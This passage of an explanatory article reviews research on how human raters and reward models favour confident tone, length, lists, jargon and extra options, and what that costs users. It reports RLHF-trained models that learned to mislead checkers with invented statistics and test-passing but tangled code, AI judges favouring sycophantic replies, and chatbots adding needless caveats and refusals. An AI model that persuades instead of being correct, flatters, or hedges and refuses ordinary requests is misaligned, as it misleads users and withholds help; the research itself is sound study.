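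Even the low figures somewhat overstate the harm, because judges also change wrong verdicts to correct ones. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net loss of about two percentage points in accuracy. However, the researchers kept only rewritten pairs on which another strong model still agreed with the human ranking, which probably removed the most deceptive ones. Assertive wording is likely a small problem for a developer with a good judge but a large one for a developer with a cheap judge.

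Reward models can also rate a reply higher when it states high confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same reply. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the reply was good or bad.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

If raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, training may teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote short Python programs. People checked the answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both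 groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model, based on users' choices between chatbots, and another with a reward model built for the task. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the few simple tests that human checkers tend to write. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but people approved more of the answers.

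| Before and after RLHF | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Checkers' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that checkers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

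Tone was only a small part of why raters accepted wrong answers. The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, and it argued consistently where the original model had contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a checker was likely to try. Raters were supposed to judge correctness, but they were in a hurry, so anything that hid mistakes raised the score. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF likewise increased both evaluators' satisfaction and misleading claims about products.

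The experiment has serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that roughly 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories at all. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't recognize correct answers, the model could only learn to persuade. It answered about half of the two-option questions correctly both before and after training.

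Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The newer model learned little from the cut stories, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters also lack the time to read everything, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

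The finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still holds, but the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models is now weaker. The corrected run suggests that when a model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it, being right is the easiest way to score well. The danger is greatest for questions the rater cannot check, which become more common as people give assistants harder work.

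### What misplaced confidence costs the user

In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to confident and hesitant answers. Participants played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI helper called Marvin. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or made a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it hedged. "It's Nouakchott" therefore sounds about as sure to users as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", so the plain style that raters preferred gives users no reason to check the answer.

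New groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with full answers. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players could gain only by considering how sure it sounded. After each decision they learned whether they had been right.

| Marvin's tone | Correct decisions while the tone was sometimes misleading | Correct decisions once the tone was reliable |
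|---|---|---|
| Always matched the answer | – | 97% |
| Certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

When Marvin's tone reliably showed whether its answers were right, people who knew almost none of the capitals made nearly perfect decisions. Players who saw just five confident mistakes did worse, even during the 30 rounds that followed, when Marvin's tone was accurate again. They had also begun to trust some of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

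The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. The game was also easier than real life because it revealed every mistake immediately. Someone who gets a wrong tax deadline from a chatbot may not discover the error for months and has no chance to adjust until then.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the answers' actual accuracy. In both studies, the remedy was wording that showed users which answers were likely and which were doubtful.

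### When caution is the problem

Players also lost points when Marvin hedged needlessly. During the hedging, 66% of their decisions were correct, compared with 76% when Marvin was overconfident, because they kept looking up answers that were right. Players recovered fully once the hedging stopped, but they could not do so with a chatbot that always hedges. If every reply ends with "please verify this with a professional", users cannot tell from the warning which replies need verifying, and they soon learn to skip it.

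In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a ChatGPT update that March, OpenAI said users had found the previous version overly cautious or preachy, and that the new one gave fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats. In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model starts by explaining at length what it won't calculate, while the newer one asks for the arrow's weight and speed.

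Most of what OpenAI cut was disclaimers about safety, moralizing openings and lines such as "Stop. Take a breath." These don't tell the user how likely an answer is to be true, so removing them doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident. OpenAI also reported that on questions in fields such as medicine and law, the rate of made-up claims fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. The announcement gives no figures on calibration or on whether users made better decisions. Fewer caveats could mean fewer empty warnings or fewer useful expressions of doubt, and users who rate a reply immediately may like both changes equally.

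### Paying a model to admit doubt

When the right answers are known, training can directly reward a model for admitting doubt. The simplest scoring scheme, one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, encourages guessing instead, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. If a wrong answer loses w points and "I don't know" still earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

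To reward degrees of confidence, developers can have the model state a probability c with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The penalty is (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, claiming 70% costs 0.21 on average, while claiming 90% or 50% costs 0.25. Too much doubt is as expensive as too much confidence. The penalty has a loophole if used alone, because a model can give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Adding a point for each correct answer closes it. An honest model's average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so it gains by being right more often as well as by reporting its doubts accurately.

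In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), researchers trained small models on mathematics with several reward schemes. Rewarding only correctness left a three-billion-parameter model overconfident, while two rewards based on the Brier penalty left it well calibrated. Results were similar for other small models and datasets, with one exception that the researchers attributed to badly formatted replies.

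Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers, which it can't do for advice about whether to leave a job. Good calibration on a first answer also may not last through a conversation. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, trivia questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. Its calibration error rose from 6 points to 26, mostly because it was overconfident, and it abandoned right answers for wrong ones far more often than wrong ones for right ones. The study measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own words, not by its tone. Adding a small network trained to estimate confidence at every turn cut the error after pushback to about 2 points.

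Users who rate replies after seeing the outcome would catch some confident mistakes, but each rating covers only one reply. Answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that the confidence was misplaced. Users will also give top ratings to an assistant that guessed confidently and happened to be right. Developers can detect such guessing only by comparing stated confidence with results over thousands of replies, which doesn't require asking users how satisfied they were.

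## Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

A chatbot asked about the benefits of exercise can reply with one sentence or with a page of headings and bullet points. Raters may prefer the page because it contains more information, or only because it seems to have taken more effort. Length, layout and vocabulary are harder to assess than flattery because each is sometimes useful. A longer reply may include a warning the user needs, and technical terms save a specialist time.

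### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of replies to study five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To separate each feature from whatever usually comes with it, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add only that feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because a model tends to alter other things when it rewrites a text, and both of these versions had been rewritten. In one example, adding jargon turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

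Each feature had 100 pairs of replies. Three paid raters voted on each pair for every feature except vagueness. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, and three of the study's researchers voted on those pairs. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the same replies.

The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a person or model picks the version with more of the feature. It also measures miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model's pick differs from the human majority's. This use of the term is unrelated to stated confidence. If people and a model each pick the longer reply in 30 pairs out of 100, their skews are identical, but they could still disagree on as many as 60 pairs.

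| Feature added | Reward models choosing the version with more of it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% |

Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, which is no better than chance. The AI judges' choices differed from people's most on length and vagueness. Unlike the reward models, the AI judges also chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time.

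Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice in only about one in six length pairs, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Even a perfect model of the average rater would often disagree with a panel of three. The shares in the table are more reliable, because guessing alone would have put the human figure for length near 50%, well above 33.7%.

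Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between a reply having more of a feature and being chosen. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People did like lists, so their average for the other four features must have been lower. Much of the weakness for padding and jargon seems to come from the reward model that stands in for raters, although the usual account is that training passes on the raters' own weakness.

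A sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data suggests how this happens. When only one reply in a pair used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Those replies also differed in many other ways, and replies with technical terms may often be better informed. A reward model that learns only from the choices can mistakenly reward the jargon itself, and training a chatbot with it could then magnify the error. By the formula for ideal training, with a β of 0.1 and jargon in 10% of replies at the start, a 54.4% preference would raise the share to 39%. When little else differed, people chose the reply with jargon 20.9% of the time, and training on that preference would practically eliminate jargon.

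When a reward model disagrees with a human rating, though, the model is not always wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an older reward model that contradicted the human choice on 26% of its own training pairs. The model had also contradicted the human choice on most of these pairs before training. On the pairs it contradicted both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. The humans may have chosen carelessly, or the two models may share a bias.

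### What people reward in ordinary comparisons

When replies differ in many ways at once, people often choose the longer one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose users compare two models' replies during their own conversations. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) shorter than the other reply, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also favored replies that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought.

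This fits the results from the paired rewrites if people value what longer replies usually contain. In an ordinary pair, the longer reply often covers more, but GPT-4o was instructed to add only length in the rewrites.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to mark which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, then measured how far the marks matched people's votes beyond chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The data were 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous replies from two models and vote. Structured formatting (0.17) and wordiness (0.16) matched the votes better than factual correctness did (0.11). However, the measure gives more weight to traits on which replies often differ, and both replies may be correct, so these figures don't show that voters care more about formatting than about truth. On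 another dataset, experts also tended to prefer wordier replies, though slightly less than non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo did (about 0.31, 0.37 and 0.38 respectively).

Testing a preset list of traits can't reveal traits that aren't on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead identified traits from the data in seven preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes any pair of replies using a few of 32 recurring differences. A language model named each difference after reading examples of it. The researchers then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

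In the Chatbot Arena votes, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about users' values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, while a direct, on-topic answer raised it by 36. Direct answers did well across the datasets, which is consistent with people's dislike of vagueness in the paired rewrites.

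Although raters preferred lists on average, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs, and no other preference varied as much from person to person. An assistant trained on the pooled choices would give these people lists too. Developers could let users choose the layout, which is much less risky than tailoring an assistant to their politics.

Some public leaderboards now try to subtract the influence of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena. The ordinary ranking gives each model a Bradley-Terry score, here called s. Style control adds four terms, for the differences between the two replies in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages:

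P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))]

Each z is a difference in style between two replies, and each γ (gamma) measures how much voters favor it. For length, z is (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), rescaled, so 20 extra tokens produce a much larger z between two short replies than between two long ones. Estimating everything together gave a γ of 0.249 for length and only 0.031 for lists. A one-unit advantage in length therefore raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to about 56%. With style controlled, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

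The figure for lists was 0.111 when length was left out of the calculation, so much of their apparent appeal came from appearing in longer replies. This is hard to reconcile with the 19-point advantage for formatting that Movva and colleagues found after allowing for length. They treated headings, lists and bold type as one feature, left out mathematics and coding questions, and measured length differently, any of which could explain the gap.

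Style control can also deny a model credit it deserves. If a reply is longer because it explains its reasoning, the calculation may attribute part of its success to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomized trials. The Arena team later added a control for emotional tone, after newer models had begun to sound more expressive, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

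Rankings that reward style give developers a reason to tune for it. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found the Arena version wordier in nearly every pair of replies, with more bold type and a more enthusiastic tone.

### Repairs that overshoot or move the problem

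Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, such as padding or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, so that the feature appeared only in losing replies. Training on such pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together brought the reward models' choices closer to people's preferences. The models chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1%, the version with jargon in just over 23%, down from 47.5%, and the vague version in 38.5%, down from about 61%. Their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

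When the researchers corrected for length alone, the reward models' disagreement with people over individual length pairs fell by only 3.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A reward model can pick the longer reply about as often as people do but in different pairs. For features that the reward models had not favored more than people did, the correction tended to overshoot. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, although both changes could be due to chance. The study counts any departure from people's choices as an error, which is a doubtful standard for sycophancy because people rate it highly even when it seems to harm them.

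Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that newer reward models commonly overcorrect for a preference for long answers. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model favored the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long.

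The researchers' own fix needs no retraining. A reward model represents each reply as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one to get a direction, p, that corresponds to wordiness. Replacing h with h − (p·h)p removes the part of h in that direction. The method greatly reduced the biases for or against length, hedging and an answer's position, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test. It did not work well for sycophancy or for bias toward particular models' writing styles, which seem to involve more than one simple direction.

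A fix that works as intended can still cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a good reward model, but subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a reply.

| After training | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
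| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A likely reason is that a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" uses up tokens, and reward models tend to give hedged replies lower scores anyway. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall, so a developer who tested only those would have noticed the shorter replies but not the harm.

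A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter, presumably because agreement needs less explanation. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

Developers often check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that overshoots or shifts the problem to another feature, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply. The effect of training depends on the replies the assistant tends to produce, and the fixed set may contain few like them.

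Measuring the correlation between length and reward across many prompts can hide a length bias among replies to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in training. One published correction cut the average correlation across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models then tended to score shorter replies higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their length bias in either direction before the correction.

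Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train an assistant, or to select its replies, and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. Some newer methods correct several features together, such as the one in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), which covers length, variety of vocabulary and sentiment. This leaves fewer features for training to exaggerate, but it can still exaggerate one that nobody is measuring.

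### What the extra words cost the reader

Evidence on later harm to users is limited. The most useful experiment would randomly assign people a concise or padded reply, then later test whether they had found, understood and remembered the fact they needed. The closest studies lack one or more parts of this design.

Reading time is the easiest effect of length to estimate. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model, rather than timing readers, to predict an average of about 230 milliseconds per word. At that rate, the 306 words of padding in Fein and colleagues' longer mathematics answers would take 70 seconds to read, and 2,000 extra tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, would take nearly six minutes. People skim, so the real times are probably shorter. AI rewriting doesn't necessarily increase reading time. The AI rewrites in the reading-time study had a slightly higher predicted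 time per word than the human originals but were shorter, so the predicted total was 1.2% lower.

Chatbots often write more than a question calls for. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared replies from models that are now old with reference answers and found that most of the models wrote several times as much as the task required. Steyvers and colleagues found that the extra length can also lead people to trust an answer more than they should.

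Studies of comprehension have had mixed results. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students who had told an AI tutor they were confused showed less understanding after longer replies and were more likely to say they were confused again. But the researchers did not control reply length, and harder problems may have needed longer replies. Replies that made an idea concrete were associated with better understanding, even after allowing for length.

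*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyzed real conversations about finance and found that the relationship between reply length and misunderstanding depended on how difficult the language was and how densely the reply packed information. Among replies written in difficult language, longer ones were associated with fewer misunderstandings, possibly because they left room for explanation. Shortening every reply could therefore make some harder to follow.

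In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomized study of difficult language, Google researchers assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts on subjects such as law, finance and medicine or versions simplified by a language model. Readers of the simplified versions rated the task 0.33 points easier on a 5-point scale. The researchers also tested comprehension and concluded that language models can make complex information easier to understand. The texts were published documents, not chatbot replies, so the study supports plain wording in general but doesn't show how much harm a chatbot's jargon does.

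Later feedback would probably catch some of these problems. A confused user often asks again, so a rating that depends on the rest of the conversation could penalize a reply that was too dense or too long. Wasted time is harder to notice, because the user never sees the shorter reply. Users may not mark down vague advice even if they rate it after seeing the outcome, since no result can contradict a statement such as "exercise supports health".

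## Extra options and alternatives

Replies often get longer because they give several answers where the user needed one. Someone who asks for a subject line for an email about a broken boiler may get seven. An extra option is any answer, plan or draft offered as an alternative to the first. It is useful if it gives the user a fair chance of ending up with something better than the first suggestion, and surplus if it only adds to what they must read and compare. An option that is useful to a reader who knows the subject may be surplus for one who can't tell which option is better.

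### Why a longer menu can win ratings

A rater doesn't have to use anything on the list and can judge it by its best item. If each subject line has a 40% chance of suiting the rater, independently of the others, a reply with five of them has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of containing at least one that suits. Reading the rest takes the rater a few seconds. A list also looks thorough, and raters in ordinary comparisons tend to favor longer replies.

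The user has to pick. That is easy with subject lines, because people usually recognize one they like, but much harder with five possible causes of a chest pain. Suppose the likeliest answer has probability p₁ of being right, a second answer has probability p₂, and they can't both be right. A user who sees only the likeliest answer ends up right with probability p₁. A user who sees both has to choose, and picks the right answer, if it is there, with probability s. Adding the second answer helps only if s(p₁ + p₂) is greater than p₁, which means

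s > p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If a chatbot's first answer has a 60% chance of being right and a second option has a 20% chance, adding the second option helps only if the user picks the right answer more than 75% of the time when it is listed. If the chances are 30% and 25%, about 55% is enough. A rater who gives credit whenever the right answer is on the list is in effect assuming that users always pick it, so any extra option with some chance of being right looks like an improvement.

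No published preference study seems to vary the number of options while holding length constant. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related comparison, in which an AI judge scored two kinds of reply to underspecified requests. Replies that offered several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. The comparison left out replies that settled on a single answer, and the paper reports no adjustment for length, so the result doesn't show that the judge preferred replies because they offered options.

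Human raters disagree about how much a reply should include. In one study, raters split over two replies to a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. The researchers also found that standard reward models favored one reply about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training with such models could therefore make a chatbot habitually offer lists of options that only a narrow majority of raters prefer.

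People may also like lists only when they contain few options. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators chose, for each of 100 ambiguous questions, between seeing answers to every interpretation at once and first saying which one they meant. All three favored the full list only when a question had at most three interpretations. But more interpretations also meant more text, so the annotators may have been reacting to length.

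### Choosing among a chatbot's diagnoses

The best direct evidence of how a menu of options can harm users comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They said what care they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups consulted a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

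Other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as right if it included at least one of them.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

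On their own, the models named relevant conditions in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Fewer than 44.2% of participants using the models chose the right level of care, about the same as in the control group. The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of participants using the models.

A reply that named several conditions counted towards the 94.9% if just one was relevant, so the score doesn't measure how well a user could choose among them. The same rule applied to participants, who would have been right about two-thirds of the time or more if they had copied out every condition the model mentioned. Instead, they narrowed the list and chose little better than they would have at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33,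 of which 38.7% were correct. In the notation above, s was at most about one-half.

The study did not vary how many conditions the models suggested, so it can't show that a shorter list would have helped. Much of the loss happened earlier, when people described their symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added to it later in only seven of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) takes the study as evidence that evaluations should test whether a model asks the key questions before it advises. This explanation fits the fall from about 95% to between 66 and 73% fairly well, but it is less convincing for the further fall to under 34.5%, because by then the model had already named a relevant condition and the participant had left it out.

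In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. A language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The same advice was evidently easier for a language model to use than for a person, though the simulated patients may also have described their symptoms better.

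The three assistants date from 2024. Newer ones probably list the right condition more often, but that wouldn't necessarily make it easier to spot. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on what care to seek, describes the same difficulty with actions instead of diagnoses. A reply may combine home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, each medically reasonable, and leave the user unsure whether to rest or go to the hospital.

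### Jam, chocolates and choice overload

Most psychological research on choice overload, in which too many options can make people less likely to choose or less happy with their choice, is about shopping, which few medical decisions resemble. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam with their discount coupon, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. Similarly, a rater can like a reply that offers many options without having to choose one.

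Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, against 6.3 for those with 6. A rating of the menu would have favored the 30 chocolates, even though people who chose from 6 liked their chocolate more.

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was d = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options did harm. A repeat of the jam experiment in a German supermarket found no harm, and neither did a repeat with chocolates. Published studies were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that the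 effect looked larger in the literature than it was.

An average near zero can include real effects in both directions, and the results varied more than chance would easily explain. People who already knew what they liked, or knew the product well, tended to do better with more options. In individual experiments, overload occurred when people were short of time, had to justify their choice, or had to compare options on many attributes.

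*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out when choice overload occurs. It was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. The overall effect was significant after accounting for these factors. Many requests to chatbots probably meet several of these conditions, since people often ask because they don't know the subject and want to make the decision easier.

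In the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, though, the "small" sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. A chatbot's list of five would have counted as small, so this research doesn't show whether five options are worse than one. There is also no correct choice of jam, so shopping experiments can detect dissatisfaction and indecision, but not the kind of mistake people made in the medical study.

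*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models a person who wants to keep their worst possible regret as small as possible. Adding options makes this person less willing to search, because they fear wasting effort on the wrong ones. In the model, a recommendation eases the problem by giving the person somewhere to start. A chatbot could likewise put its preferred answer first, explain the choice, and mention one alternative and when it would be better.

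### When alternatives help

Alternatives are most clearly worthwhile when a request has several meanings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) pairs each answer with the interpretation it assumes. If someone asks "What other state ruled it?" about Bohemia, one answer is "Greater Moravia", paired with a note that this assumes the user meant Bohemia's predecessor. Users know what they meant, so they can find the right pair without knowing any history, and s is close to 1. The method aims for at most five pairs. When there are more interpretations than that, the researchers suggest that asking the user which one they meant may work better.

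A second answer can also protect the user when the most likely one may well be wrong. Some systems use a method called conformal prediction to list more answers when the model is less certain. The method sizes the list so that it includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time on average. An easy case might produce one answer and a hard case six. In a preregistered trial with three classification tasks, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with these lists than with lists of a fixed length, though not always faster than with no list.

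*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports an experiment with 600 people in which lists sized to the model's uncertainty improved accuracy on images unlike those the model had learned from. On familiar kinds of images, the lists reduced accuracy compared with a fixed number of top predictions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that even a list that reliably contains the right answer doesn't determine how best to choose from it.

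For some questions, the right answer depends on the user's values. Three flatmates could divide the rent equally, by room size or by income, and a chatbot that named only one of these would be making part of the decision for them. The options it lists should differ in substance, unlike ten versions of splitting by room size. Two short alternatives might start a conversation that the flatmates need to have.

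Writers often want suggestions to react to. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), people were more likely to accept a suggested continuation of their text when they saw three suggestions than when they saw one. The difference was smaller when they could tell the model what they wanted, which suggests that extra options help partly because they make up for missing instructions. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021), 30 people writing emails typically preferred to see three or four suggestions at once. They accepted only about one suggestion for every seven lists they called up, but 12 of them said the lists gave them ideas about what to write, so a suggestion can be useful even if nobody picks it. However, these suggestions were only a few words long, and reading four of them is much less work than reading four drafts of a letter.

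### Telling useful alternatives from clutter

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to receive a single answer, a recommendation with two alternatives, or three unranked options, then follow them until they had acted. The single answer would need extra explanation to match the others in length.

When a question has a right answer, correctness is the most informative result, but researchers should ask each participant for one final choice. If they accept any correct item, as Bean and colleagues did, a participant who copies the whole list gets credit without choosing. For matters of taste, they could check whether people made a decision and whether they later switched. Someone may sensibly put off a decision to wait for a better option, so researchers would have to ask people why they delayed.

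Regret and satisfaction need to be measured more carefully. Chernev and colleagues found that measures of satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice and willingness to switch detected overload equally well. With chatbots, measuring regret could unfairly favor single answers, because people who saw no alternatives have nothing specific to wish they had chosen. It could also miss a wrong answer if the user never discovers the error. Scheibehenne and colleagues recommend asking separately about the overall experience, the decision process and the chosen option, because participants may otherwise confuse them. The question about the chosen option matters most for judging how useful an extra option is.

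Any improvement from extra options has to be weighed against the time users spend reading them. A second laptop recommendation is worth two minutes of reading if it saves the buyer $200, but seven subject lines waste the minute it takes to compare them if the user ends up with the same email the first would have produced.

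## Offers of more help at the end of a reply

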